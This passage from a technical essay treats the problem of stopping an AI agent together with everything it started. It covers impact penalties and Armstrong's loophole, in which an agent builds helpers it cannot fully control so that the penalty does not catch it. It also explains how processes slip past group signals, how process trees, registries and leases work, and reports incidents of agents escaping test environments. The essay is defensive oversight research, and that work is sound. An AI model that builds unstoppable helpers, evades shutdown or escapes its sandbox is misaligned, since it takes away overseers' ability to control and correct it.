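| Agent's greatest ability to reach the red button | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Largest penalty in any turn | 0.47 | 0 | 0 |

If the penalty is weighted heavily enough, the agent won't take the short route itself. Building the helper is then worth more than four times as much as taking the long route. The helper passes as close to the red button as the agent would have, but the agent's measured ability stays at 0.43 because the agent hasn't moved. Counting losses too would not change the helper's column.

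This works only if the helper ignores some of the agent's orders. If the agent could send the helper onto the red button as it went past, the agent's own ability would rise to 0.9 and the penalty would apply. The penalty gives the agent a reason to build helpers that it can't fully control, which is a problem for overseers who hoped to stop the helpers through the agent.

The helper has even more freedom if the penalty compares each action only with doing nothing on that one turn. Once the helper is running, the agent can do nothing forever, and the penalty stays at zero whatever the helper does. The agent only has to avoid a penalty while building the helper, which it can do by programming the helper to stay out of the way if the agent ever heads for the red button and to act freely otherwise. The full version of the penalty that Turner and colleagues tested also accounts for later turns.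 This prevents the helper from having complete freedom, but still allows the case in the table.

Armstrong found that helpers don't undermine the other half of the penalty, which counts losses, as long as the comparison is with never having acted. If the copying script deleted the old database, the migration agent would lose the use of those records, and that loss would count even though the script did the deleting. But a spare copy of the script with a working access key takes nothing away from the agent, so it might not count at all. The penalty would thus discourage the agent from leaving behind damage but not capable programs, which a stop order has to reach.

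### Can the measure be repaired?

Armstrong gave a starker example in *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* (2020). The penalty keeps the agent away from squares that would let it teleport anywhere, so it builds a helper that walks onto one. In a comment below the post, Turner accepted that an agent can make its measured power differ from the power it actually exerts. He considered this the main open problem in measuring impact. But he expected that researchers could define an agent's own power robustly, because he thought the problem came from a design choice, not from the difficulty of specifying what people value.

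Armstrong argued in the same comments that the penalty refers only to the first agent. The helper can offset any change by helping or hindering that agent, and is otherwise free to become powerful. Another reader doubted this, arguing that if the helper would later have to weaken the agent to keep its measured abilities constant, building the helper should already incur a large penalty, unless the weakening was reversible. Armstrong replied that the helper apparently needs no constraint except on the first action.

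In a comment on the illustrated post, one reader said the loophole arose because the penalty didn't distinguish helpers from human beings. Whether parents are responsible for a vase their son breaks depends partly on his age, and the commenter thought a robust measure would need similarly detailed rules. Turner called responsibility "a red herring" and said simple measures already worked in complex environments.

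Neither Armstrong nor Turner settled the question by experiment. Armstrong designed the helpers himself, so his examples show that the penalty rewards them, but not that a trained agent would discover them. He also conceded that a larger set of auxiliary goals puts many more constraints on the helper, though he expected a capable agent to satisfy them. Turner's confidence depended on a definition of power that he had not yet given.

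Armstrong considers fixing this by adding the helper's abilities to the penalty, but then somebody would have to define what counts as a helper, which is the problem that limiting influence was supposed to avoid. The helper could even be a boulder that the agent rolls onto the blue button, and it makes no sense to ask how well a boulder could pursue some other goal.

A more recent method drops the agent's abilities from the formula. In Overman and Bayati (2026), *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, several overseers score every action the agent proposes. An overseer can be a smaller model or a simple automatic check. The penalty adds up how far their scores for an action differ from their scores for a cautious default, such as doing nothing. After each step, the method adjusts the strictness:

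new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss, between 0 and 1, records whether the step did harm, α is the rate of harm the designers will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. The agent becomes more cautious after a harmful step and less cautious after harmless ones. On a modified set of coding tasks, weaker overseers kept a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent close to the target rate of harm.

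An agent gains nothing here by keeping its own abilities constant, since nobody measures them. An overseer that notices a proposal to start an unstoppable script can also score it very differently from doing nothing. But the overseers score only what the agent proposes, so they never score the script's later actions. The guarantee on the rate of harm has a related weakness, because it requires harm to become rare once the agent has been cautious enough for long enough, and the migration script would keep copying wrong dates however long the agent did nothing.

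Nayebi's caution utility also leaves out what the agent could do later. It compares the agent's beliefs about the world before and after a single round, so it could miss a helper that waits a round before acting, unless one of the quantities it tracks depends on whether the helper exists.

### A causal test for agents

A precise definition of an agent would help with both Hudson's list and the repair to Turner's formula. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define agents roughly as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

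They illustrate the test with a mouse that can go left or right. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time, and ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way 25 per cent of the time. Going right therefore finds the cheese 70 per cent of the time, and going left finds it 30 per cent of the time. The test has two main steps:

1. Change where the cheese usually is, and let the mouse learn about it. If the mouse starts going left, its choice responds to the change.
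2. Cut the connection between the mouse's choice and where it ends up, then move the cheese again. If the choice no longer responds, the mouse had been responding because of what its choice could achieve.

A further experiment distinguishes what the mouse values for its own sake from what it uses as a means. If its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so position was only a means. Kenton and colleagues prove that such experiments correctly identify every decision and goal, assuming, among other things, that every agent chooses optimally and that the experimenters can change each causal link in a way the agents can learn about.

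Whether something counts as an agent can depend on how much of the system the experimenter includes. If somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat keeps working as before, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say that, similarly, the process of training a model by reinforcement learning is an agent, but the finished model usually isn't, because its policy no longer adapts.

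The nightly job in the migration is like the thermostat. If somebody changed the system so that reporting a mismatch deleted both records, the job would still send its reports. The agent that scheduled the job would have written it differently if it had known about the change, so the agent and the job together pass the test. Once the engineer stops the agent on Tuesday, only the job remains, and it fails the test.

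The testing agent at the other firm is a less clear case. Its model's parameters are probably fixed while it works, which counts against calling it an agent. But Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents because people usually adapt when told that their actions have new consequences, and a message might have the same effect on a language model. If the testing agent learned that every failed test now deleted a customer's record, it would probably test differently. By that standard it is an agent, but the company would struggle to confirm this because it can't freely experiment on a system that another firm runs.

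The copying script fails the test because it would write the same swapped dates whatever effect they had. But the script is the part of the migration doing the damage, and a stop order that covered only the agents would leave it running until Thursday. A system boundary drawn around the agents would therefore be in the wrong place, even if "agent" were perfectly defined.

The test could still help overseers decide how to stop something. If someone revokes a script's database key, the script won't look for another way in unless its author programmed it to. A system that adapts to the results of its actions might, and overseers would have to plan for that.

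### Predicting whether a helper will misbehave

Overseers might instead check that a helper is safe before it starts, whether or not it is an agent. Nayebi's Proposition 4 shows that no algorithm can do this correctly for every pair of agent and environment. An agent counts as safe here only if there is no chance that it will ever break Nayebi's conditions for corrigibility, for instance by interfering with the off switch.

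The proof relies on the halting problem, a classic result in computer science. No algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually finish or run for ever. Nayebi's argument then takes four steps:

1. Suppose that a perfect safety checker exists.
2. Take any program P, and build an agent that does one forbidden thing if P finishes and otherwise stays idle.
3. This agent misbehaves at some point if and only if P finishes.
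4. The checker's answer about the agent would therefore reveal whether P finishes. No algorithm can do that for every P, so the checker can't exist.

Nayebi extends the result to checkers that can also consult an existing oversight method, such as a debate between models.

Many particular agents are still easy to check, because the result is about checking every possible agent. For example, the copying script works through a fixed list of batches, so a programmer can read it and see whether it ever checks for a stop order. A checker could also be useful if it approved the programs it can verify and rejected the rest. Nayebi lists three ways forward: allow only kinds of agent that a checker can handle, accept statistical assurance, or combine incentives with detection and response. He thinks people are unlikely to accept the first, so he pursues the other two.

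According to his Proposition 5, a randomised algorithm can decide fairly quickly whether an agent is safe over a limited number of future steps. The check reveals only the verdict, so the agent's owner can keep its parameters and users' records private. If neither the agent nor its environment involves chance, the check is possible because the checker can simulate both for the required number of steps.

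Randomness makes Nayebi's claim harder to accept as stated, because he defines a safe agent as one whose probability of misbehaving is exactly zero. An agent might pick a hundred random bits and misbehave only if they solve a certain logical puzzle. To decide whether this agent is safe, the checker must decide whether the puzzle has any solution, and there is no known fast way to do this for all such puzzles. Repeated simulations can still show that misbehaviour is unlikely within the period, which may be enough in practice.

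Even then, the checker needs a description of the environment as well as the agent. For the migration, that would include both databases and the other firm's testing agent, and the simulation would have to run as far as Thursday.

Both propositions concern predicting what an agent will do, so neither limits what a stop can reach. An operating system can end a process without determining whether the program would have finished by itself. The engineer could likewise kill the agent in Nayebi's proof, whatever P is. The halting problem therefore doesn't rule out a broad stop, though one may fail for practical reasons.

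Overseers who want to stop only the descendants that would eventually cause harm have to predict which ones those are, and no algorithm can always do that. Stopping everything the agent started avoids the problem but also ends harmless work. In the migration, the engineer would lose the nightly comparison along with the script, and would still need a way to find both.

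## Tracing and stopping everything the agent started

If the system is defined by descent, a stop order covers everything the agent started and everything those programs started in turn. Overseers only have to know what started a script, which a computer can record at the time. They don't have to decide whether the script counts as an agent or predict whether it will cause harm. The definition also covers programs nobody approved. In the database migration, an unapproved second copy of the copying script is part of the system because the agent started it, just as it started the original.

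New programs become part of the system when they start, so nobody has to revise the definition when the agent finds a new way to do its work. Overseers need a reliable record of which program started which, but operating systems keep only part of that record.

### What happens to a child when its parent ends

A process is a running program, and the operating system gives each one a number. When one process creates another, the system records which is the parent and which is the child. On Linux and similar systems, however, "termination of a process does not directly terminate its children" (POSIX Programmer's Manual, *_Exit(3p)*).

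The rule has two indirect exceptions. When the process in charge of a terminal ends, the system sends a hang-up signal to the programs in that terminal's foreground. It also sends one to a process group that loses its last link to a parent outside the group, if any member of the group is paused. Programs normally exit on receiving this signal, but they can ignore it. The copying script runs in the background and isn't paused, so neither exception would end it.

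The system's record of a process's parent also changes when that parent exits. According to Linux man-pages' *_exit(3)*, the children normally pass to init, the first process on the machine. Agents often start background work through a short-lived command shell. If the shell that launched the copying script has already exited, the system lists the script as a child of init, along with many unrelated programs, and an engineer who looked up the agent's children on Tuesday wouldn't find it.

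A program can prevent this by registering as a "subreaper", which Linux man-pages' *PR_SET_CHILD_SUBREAPER(2const)* (2026) describes as taking over init's role for its descendants. If the harness registered as one, the orphaned script would become the harness's child. As long as the harness was still running, the engineer could then trace the script to the agent, but not to the subagent that had launched it.

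### Process groups, control groups and containers

Because parentage is so easy to lose, engineers usually put related processes in a group and stop the group.

The oldest kind on Linux is the process group. A child process starts in its parent's group, and one signal can reach every member. *Graceful Shutdown*, from the documentation for agnt, a tool that manages programs during software development, gives the example of a command that starts a web server and a code checker. The web server then starts a third program to rebuild files when they change. Killing only the original process leaves the others running, so agnt signals the whole group.

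But a process can leave its group. According to Linux man-pages' *setpgid(2)*, it can switch to another group in the same session, which is a set of process groups that may share a terminal. It can also start a new session, where it is the only member of a new group, according to Arch Linux's manual. Background services commonly do this so that they keep running after the terminal closes. A copying script written the same way would escape a signal sent to the agent's group, even though nobody meant it to.

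Control groups are harder to leave. Heo (2015), in *Control Group v2*, the official Linux documentation, explains that every process belongs to exactly one control group and that a new process starts in its parent's. A process stays in its group even if it starts a new session or loses its parent, and leaves only if someone moves it. An ordinary user can do that only with write access to the membership lists of both the destination and the nearest group that contains the old and new locations. Unless it has administrator rights, an agent confined to one branch of the hierarchy can therefore rearrange its processes within that branch but can't move any of them out.

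Overseers can pause a control group, kill everything in it, or check whether it still contains a live process. Many Linux machines run their services under systemd, which gives each service its own control group. In the mode that Debian's manual calls "control-group", stopping a service kills every process left in its group. If the company had run the migration agent as a service in this mode, stopping it would have ended both copies of the script, including the one missing from Monday's plan.

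Containers, which run programs in a partly separate environment, usually add a process namespace that numbers its processes separately. According to Linux man-pages' *pid_namespaces(7)*, a process can't move from its namespace into the enclosing one. If the first process in the namespace ends, the kernel (the core of the operating system) kills all the others and allows no new ones there. But containers and control groups don't always coincide. *[PATCH 1/5] cgroup* (Brauner, 2021) describes containers that deliberately share a control group with processes outside their namespace, and others that have no separate namespace. An engineer who stops "the container" needs to know which arrangement the company uses.

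All these mechanisms depend on which process created another, and the creator isn't always the process that asked for it. The agent in the migration added an entry to the scheduler, which creates a new process to run the nightly job at two o'clock. That process starts in the scheduler's control group, so killing the agent's group wouldn't stop it. The same happens when an agent asks a container service to start something.

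### A registry of who started what

An operating system also records parentage only on its own machine. If an agent sends a task to another server, that server records its own task runner as the parent. Stopping the agent's descendants across several machines therefore requires a shared registry. Each entry needs the task's identifier, its parent's identifier, the machine it runs on and a way to stop it. Anyone can then reconstruct the tree by following the parents' identifiers.

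Scheduled jobs belong in the registry too, even when they aren't running. For the migration, the nightly job's entry would list the agent as its parent and disabling the schedule as the way to stop it.

The registry is complete only if nothing can start without an entry. The simplest way to ensure this is to make the harness or task runner request permission from the registry before starting anything, and to have the registry write the entry before it grants permission. If a machine fails between those two steps, overseers may spend a few minutes looking for a task that never started. If the registry granted permission first, the same failure could leave a task running with no record of it.

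OpenClaw's *Sub-agents* describes how a current framework tracks and limits the subagents an agent starts. Each subagent's session name includes its chain of descent, and by default a subagent can't create subagents of its own. If the owner allows one further level, the default limit of five active children per agent permits five direct subagents and 25 below them, though only eight subagents can run at once. These limits apply only to agents, so a subagent that can run commands may still start a script, which would need its own entry in the registry.

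If each parent agent passes a stop order to its children, a crashed parent cuts off everything below it. It is safer for the registry to send the order directly to every descendant, or for another layer to enforce it. Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, describes a product that records each subagent's parent and checks for a stop before every tool call, so the agents don't have to pass the order on. That check would not stop the copying script, because the script makes no tool calls.

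### The stop procedure

With a registry in place, overseers can stop the whole tree in five steps:

1. **Bar new starts.** The registry refuses permission to every task in the tree, and overseers disable the tree's scheduled jobs.
2. **List the live descendants.** The list combines the registry's entries with the processes that each machine finds in the agent's control group.
3. **Order them all to stop.** Each task gets a short time to reach a safe state, after which its machine kills it.
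4. **Wait for confirmation or lapse.** Each machine confirms that the processes have ended. If a machine doesn't answer, overseers wait until its lease runs out.
5. **List again.** If anything remains, repeat from step 3 until the list is empty.

The program that carries out these steps has to run outside the tree. Brauner points out that a process that kills its own control group dies with it. If the program died this way partway through the shutdown, the other machines could keep running.

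A lease is a permission that expires at a set time unless somebody renews it. Suppose each machine may run the agent's tasks for five minutes at a time, and the registry stops renewing that permission in step 1. A machine that has lost its network connection should then stop the tasks within five minutes, if it enforces the limit itself. Without a lease, overseers can't tell whether a silent machine has stopped the tasks or has only lost its connection.

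Barring new starts comes first because a list goes out of date while people act on it. Suppose 40 processes each start one helper a minute, and a sweep takes ten seconds from making the list to stopping everything on it. If all 40 keep running until the end of the sweep, they start

40 × 10/60 ≈ 7 helpers

that aren't on the list. A second sweep of the same length would stop those seven, but they would have started about one more in the meantime. A third or fourth sweep would probably finish the job.

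Repeated sweeps work only because each process here starts far less than one helper per sweep. If each started a helper every five seconds, it would start two during a sweep. The original 40 processes would leave at least 80 helpers running, and those would leave at least 160 more, so the sweeps would never stop them all. If overseers block new starts before the first sweep, no helpers appear at either rate, and overseers need the second list only to confirm that the first was complete.

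The same race occurs inside a single machine, where Brauner's change to Linux deals with it. Service managers such as systemd had usually killed a service by working through its control group and the groups below it. Brauner added a single command that kills a control group and everything beneath it. The kernel marks each group before killing its processes, and also kills any new process that appears in a marked group. Brauner's original documentation recommends pausing the group first if the caller needs a strict guarantee. Pausing alone isn't enough because, as Heo notes, a process can enter or leave the group if it starts a child just as the pause takes effect.

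A block on new processes only works on those that pass through it. For example, once agnt begins shutting down, it refuses to register new processes. This blocks any process agnt itself would manage, but a web server that is already running can create another process without registering it. The signal to the process group has to stop that process.

### Stopping subagents in OpenClaw

According to OpenClaw's documentation, when a user sends `/stop` in the chat where the work began, OpenClaw aborts that session and every active subagent run that came from it, including nested ones. A separate command, `/subagents kill`, stops one subagent and everything below it and leaves the rest running.

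An empty list of subagents also doesn't prove that everything has ended. According to the documentation, if a run has no recorded end after a certain time, OpenClaw stops counting it as active and drops it from the list. This keeps dead runs off the list, but runs have no time limit by default, so a subagent that is still working could disappear from it too. Subagents may also have opened browser tabs or started other processes. OpenClaw tries to close the ones it has tracked when a run finishes, but the documentation describes this cleanup as "best-effort".

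Restarting OpenClaw's central server isn't a reliable way to stop subagents either. If the restart interrupts a subagent, OpenClaw can send it a message telling it to resume, so a faulty task that an engineer meant to end might continue. OpenClaw stops this automatic recovery only when the same subagent has needed it several times in quick succession.

### Checking that the process has ended

The fourth step of the procedure depends on what counts as confirmation. ConnectOnion's *Stop Is a Process-Tree Operation* describes how the developers of another agent framework learned this by testing their own stop button. An operator let an agent run a command that simply waited for 120 seconds, then pressed Stop. The interface showed the command as interrupted, but the framework had only stopped accepting its results. The shell and the waiting process inside it were still running.

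ConnectOnion now starts such commands in a separate process group. When somebody presses Stop, it asks the whole group to end and kills whatever remains after a short grace period. The developers also wrote a test that works in four steps:

1. Start a real child process.
2. Record its process number.
3. Send the same interrupt that the Stop button sends.
4. Check that no process with that number exists.

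The last step detects the original fault because it examines the process instead of the task's status. The sample test in agnt's documentation is weaker. It checks that shutdown took less than 200 milliseconds and that agnt's own record lists the process as stopped, so it could pass while the process was still running and miss a fault like the one Li and colleagues found in Claude Code's stop tool.

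If a command started a child process in a new session, the group signal would not reach it, and ConnectOnion's test would miss it unless the developers had also recorded its process ID. The fix applies only to commands run through ConnectOnion's hosted service, and direct local calls work as before.

Overseers can check whether a process exists without disturbing it. Arch Linux's manual describes a "signal 0", which sends nothing but reveals whether a process with a given number exists. Linux reuses process numbers, though, so a late check may find an unrelated program. Checking whether the control group contains any live process avoids that problem and covers children whose numbers nobody recorded. One of Brauner's tests, which use this check, starts 100 processes, orders the kernel to kill the group and expects it still to contain live processes immediately afterwards, because even on one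 machine a successful stop command shows only that the stop has begun. The test passes only if the group later becomes empty.

### Stopping the migration by descent

How much of the migration the engineer can stop on Tuesday depends on which record the company has kept of what the agent started. The table assumes that the agent and its scripts have a control group to themselves.

| | Signal to process group | Kill control group | Stop through registry |
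|---|---|---|---|
| Copying script | If it hasn't left the group | Yes | Yes |
| Unapproved second copy | If it hasn't left the group | Yes | Only if it has an entry |
| Nightly job | No | No | Yes, by disabling the schedule |
| Testing agent at the other firm | No | No | Only by a request to that firm |

The engineer would do best to use both the registry and the control group. The engineer could find the nightly job and the testing agent through the registry, and the second copy of the script through the control group. If the engineer killed the group before disabling the restart program described earlier, that program could start the copying again.

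Killing the group immediately would leave the customers in the current batch locked, because no program can intercept the kernel's kill signal. The script needs enough warning to finish its batch. If a batch takes a minute, agnt's five-second grace period would be too short, so the company should set one that suits the job.

The shutdown still can't reach the testing agent. The registry can hold the other firm's name and an address for stop requests, but it won't list any agents that firm has hired unless the firm shares its own records. Kelly says Waxell can extend a stop to outside agents if their tool calls pass through its software, but the other firm would have to agree to that.

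Descent also misses copies of the agent's work that other people run. Suppose the agent had put its date-conversion routine into a company-wide code library, and the billing team installed the new version on Monday evening. The billing program would now swap days and months as well, but a person on another team started it. Overseers could count every program that contains the agent's code as a descendant, but the system would then grow each time somebody copied a line of that code.

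The definition covers too much in other cases. If the agent had started the new database server, the server would be the agent's descendant, and the engineer would shut it down along with the scripts. Any application that already used the new database would fail, and nobody could repair the dates until the server was running again. The same problem arises with finished work. The agent might have set up an address-checking service six months ago that engineers approved and the sales team now uses every day. Tuesday's order would end that service too, because it also descends from the agent.

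Overseers can avoid this by handing such programs to a new owner when they accept the finished work. The registry would then list the address service under the sales team, and engineers would move its processes to another control group. They would have to move every process, because Linux doesn't move existing child processes along with their parent. The agent must not be able to make such transfers itself, or it could keep any helper from being stopped.

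Handing over ownership doesn't help with a service that several people share. If the agent had sent its copying tasks to a queue that other teams also used, the tasks would be descendants but the queue would not. Killing the queue would stop everybody's work, so the engineer would need to cancel only the agent's tasks, which is possible if the queue records who submitted each one.

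## Cutting off the means to act

No program in the migration can change a customer record without access to a database. If the databases stop accepting the key in the copying script, both copies of the script stop changing records, even if the engineer doesn't know the second copy exists.

Overseers can define the system as whatever relies on a given set of resources to act: model output, credentials, network access, computing power and money. They have to know which resources the agent can use, but they can cut off a program's resources without ever finding the program. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that companies are working on ways to shut off these resources because powerful AI runs across many computers, with "no single plug to pull".

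This definition also spares some programs that a stop by descent would end. If the agent had started the new database server, revoking the agent's keys would leave the server running, because it doesn't need them. The address-checking service would also keep running if engineers had given it its own key.

Different parts of the migration depend on different resources. Suppose the databases run on separate servers, and the agent logs in to them with a token that lasts one hour. Both copies of the script and the nightly job use a key that never expires. The other firm's testing agent has its own login, which the company issued.

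| Resource withdrawn | Agent | Both copies of the script | Nightly job | Testing agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's model output | Stops | Keep copying | Gets stuck at the first mismatch | Keeps testing |
| Script's database key | Keeps working | Stop copying | Can't log in | Keeps testing |
| Network access for the agent's machine | Loses the model and the databases | Stop copying | Can't reach the databases | Keeps testing |
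| Power to the agent's machine | Stops | Stop | Can't start until the machine is back on | Keeps testing |
| Testing agent's login | Keeps working | Keep copying | Keeps running | Can't test this database |

If an agent pays for what it uses, such as rented servers, a spending limit caps how much it can buy but not how long it can act. With £50 left, it could run one server at £2 an hour for 25 hours, or a smaller one at 50p an hour for 100 hours.

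### Refusing model output

OpenAI's Control Room can cut off model output to individual research jobs. When a job is stopped, the inference engines (the models running on OpenAI's chips) reject any request that carries its identifier. According to the company's announcement, *Control Room*, the service covers all research use of its models, including training, evaluation and data processing. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) reports that a job registering for an identifier must name an approved safety case, a written argument that the work is safe enough to run. A person or a monitoring system can then order a stop.

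A job may use several models on different engines, and one engine may serve several jobs. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, a stop applies to the job's new requests on every engine and for every model. OpenAI can therefore stop one experiment without switching off an engine or interrupting the other jobs on it.

The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, a temporary store of permissions that helps the system cope with the number of requests. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* quotes OpenAI's definition of the delay, which runs from when Control Room receives the instruction to when the job can make no further progress. This excludes the time somebody needs to notice the problem and decide what to do.

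If Control Room fails, the engines refuse every request until it recovers. This blocks some harmless research during an outage, but without this rule, a fault or an attack that disabled Control Room would also remove OpenAI's ability to stop anything. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the rule applied first to research on the most advanced models, and that OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest within days. The company also checks continuously for models running outside the system.

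These are OpenAI's claims about its own service. CIOL notes that the company has published no independent test results and hasn't disclosed how often it has used Control Room to end a job, or how many of those stops followed false alarms. The service covers only research. According to Raj, OpenAI already has other systems for taking down the models it serves to customers.

A stop through Control Room also doesn't by itself take away any network access or credentials that belong to the job's own code, which can keep running.

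### Revoking keys

Nvidia, Microsoft and CrowdStrike are among the other companies that have developed kill switches or related measures since the summer's incidents with OpenAI's agents, according to the Indian Express. A buyer needs to know which resource such a product withdraws, because one that blocks model output and one that revokes database keys would stop different halves of the migration.

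Most companies that use agents buy their model output, so they can't add a check to the engine, but they can put one in front of it. Fastly's *How AI Runtime Control works* describes a commercial service that passes a customer's requests to model providers. The customer's application never holds the provider's real key. It gets a "virtual key" that works only with Fastly's service, and the customer can delete it at any time without changing their account with the provider.

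After a customer deletes a virtual key, Fastly rejects new requests that use it but lets those already under way finish. An agent could still receive an answer after the stop, and if its harness still has its other permissions, it could carry out any action in that answer.

Customers can also list several providers for one virtual key. If the first can't serve a request, Fastly tries the next, which keeps an application working when a provider has an outage. Cutting off an agent's access to one provider might therefore not stop it, because Fastly could send its requests to another. Deleting the virtual key cuts off the agent's access through that key to every provider on the list.

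Many databases check a program's key only when it connects, so a script that is already connected may keep working after the engineer revokes its key. The engineer should revoke the key first, so that the script can't reconnect, and then close its open connections.

Closing the connection in the middle of a batch would leave those customers locked until someone with a different login unlocked them, because the script can't do so without database access. If another minute of copying would do little damage, the engineer can instead tell the script to finish its batch, and can revoke the key as soon as it has.

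### How long activity can continue

Revoking a key requires somebody to remember that it exists, but a lease runs out on its own. Leases also let overseers work out in advance how long a program could continue after they order a stop.

Let D be the time from the start of a problem until somebody or something detects it. Let O be the time it then takes to decide on a stop and issue the order, and L the longest time left on any permission when the order takes effect. Then:

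time the activity lasts ≤ D + O + L

The order takes effect D + O after the problem begins, and from then on nobody renews the system's permissions. Every permission still valid expires within L, and nothing in the system can act afterwards. In the worst case, a program renewed its permission just before the order, so L equals the full length of the lease.

The bound holds only if every action requires a permission, whatever grants access checks the expiry time, and no program can get a fresh permission after the order. If a service lets requests finish after a permission has expired, as Fastly does after a key is gone, overseers must add the duration of the longest request to the bound.

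Suppose the copying script wrote its first wrong date at 3 p.m. on Monday. The engineer noticed at 3 p.m. on Tuesday and took ten minutes to issue the order, so D is 24 hours and O is ten minutes. The company's model provider uses a 35-second cache like OpenAI's, which has the same effect as a 35-second lease.

| Permission | Longest time left | Last possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Model output | 35 seconds | 35 seconds after 3.10 p.m. on Tuesday |
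| Agent's database token | 1 hour | 4.10 p.m. on Tuesday |
| Key in the copying script | No limit | No limit |

L is the longest of the three, so the migration as a whole has no bound. The script will stop on Thursday only because it will have no records left to copy. The nightly job uses the same key and never runs out of work, so it could keep logging in for years.

If the script had used a one-hour token as well, all access to the databases would have ended by ten past four on Tuesday, even if nobody had remembered the script. The problem would still have lasted 25 hours and ten minutes, including the 24 hours before anyone noticed it. A five-minute token would have saved only another 55 minutes.

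Detection and decision also took nearly all the time in a real case. In September 2026, an agent that OpenAI was training escaped its isolated environment and queried an outside chatbot. According to Diario TI, OpenAI's monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't. Staff were unsure whether to stop it and ended it by hand two and a half hours later.

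The activity thus lasted about two and three-quarter hours, and D accounted for only 15 minutes of that. A 35-second cache would have added less than half a per cent to the total. Control Room can reduce O if the monitor sends it the stop order directly, as OpenAI says it can for serious problems. But where staff make the decision, they still need to know when to stop a run.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its improved monitors to test how quickly they would detect the problem. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems.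 Staff could have taken a day to decide and still prevented the breach. However, OpenAI had already studied this incident, so the test is weaker evidence of how quickly the monitors would catch a new kind of misbehaviour.

According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, a reviewing model examines OpenAI's most advanced training runs at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work. A turn could be long, and OpenAI is moving towards checks no more than 30 minutes apart. That would limit how long a problem waits for a check, but the check can still miss it. Overseers can therefore promise a maximum for L, and perhaps for O if the stop is automatic, but not for D.

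### Choosing the length of a lease

Leases of a few seconds would be best for L, but shorter leases require more renewals. A thousand programs that each renew every 35 seconds make about 29 requests a second, whereas with one-hour leases they make about one every four seconds. OpenAI says it wants to reduce its own delay to zero, which would require handling the traffic without the cache or finding a way to cancel stored permissions immediately.

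Short leases also make programs more vulnerable to faults in the service that renews the leases. Suppose programs renew halfway through each lease, and the service fails for ten minutes. A program with a one-hour lease has at least half an hour left and keeps working. With a 35-second lease, every program stops, including those that nobody wanted to stop.

A lease can also run out at a bad moment. If the copying script's token expired mid-batch, the customers in that batch would stay locked, just as if the engineer had cut the connection. To avoid this, the script can check the token's remaining time before starting each batch. If a batch takes a minute, the script should start one only when comfortably more than a minute remains.

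### What escapes

Cutting off a resource stops only the programs that need it. The copying script would keep running if overseers withdrew only model output, and a program that does calculations on files on its own machine would keep running even if it also lost its database key and network access. Overseers would have to end that program or take away its computing power. TechRadar reports that Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, has called for kill switches built into the clusters of machines that run AI. Such a switch could stop a program whatever credentials it used, but only on machines that had one.

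Revoking the permissions issued to an agent also misses any access it has under someone else's name. An employee might have let the migration agent use her login for the old database because setting up a new one would have taken a week. That login would still work after the agent's own permissions were revoked, and the database would record the agent's changes under her name. The billing program that copied the faulty date routine would also keep its access, because it runs on the billing team's credentials.

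The company also can't withdraw model output that it doesn't supply. The testing agent runs on a model that the other firm pays for, so the company can only lock it out of the new database. OpenAI faced a similar limit in September, when its agent was getting answers from another service's chatbot. Control Room can refuse output only from engines that check with it, and the chatbot's engine did not. OpenAI could withdraw network access instead. The Insider reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after the incident and resumed on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet.

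### Innocent work that shares the resource

If the sales team's application logs in with the same key as the copying script, revoking the key stops sales as well. The engineer might hesitate to revoke it, which would lengthen O while the script keeps copying wrong dates.

The usual remedy is to give each program its own key. Fastly's customers, for example, can issue one for each application or developer. But separate keys bring back part of the problem this definition was meant to solve, because an engineer who has to revoke twelve keys can miss one. A company can avoid this by issuing all of an agent's keys under one account that no other work uses, and making sure disabling the account disables every key. The engineer can then stop everything that uses the agent's keys in one step, or revoke a single key if only one program is at fault.

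Some resources are hard to divide this way. When OpenAI found in July that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the container service its training relied on, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. The company brought the service back with restrictions, and reinforcement learning on its newest models for release stopped for two weeks.

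Computing power is easier to move from one use to another. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes early evidence that Astra, a model the company had not yet released, might have reached its "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI moved Astra into more secure environments in August. The Next Web reports that over the following week the processors allocated to models of Astra's class fell by 59.2 per cent, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the fall.

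These figures imply that the other models had started with about three times as much computing power as Astra's class, and that the total fell by only about 2 per cent. Most of the processors taken from Astra's class went to other work, so restricting one model took less computing power out of use than its lost allocation suggests. Overseers also can't judge a cut-off by total use, because anyone who watched only the total would have had trouble telling that Astra's class had lost more than half of its computing power.

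## Defining the system by who controls its parts

The company can't stop the other firm's testing agent by killing processes or revoking its own keys, but before the migration began, it could have made the firm promise to halt the agent on request. Taken literally, a definition by authority includes only what whoever orders the shutdown can control, so it would leave out the testing agent. A more demanding version includes everything that does the work of the agent being shut down. Every part then needs someone who is able, entitled and obliged to stop it when ordered.

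| Part of the migration | Able to stop it | Entitled to stop it | Obliged to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
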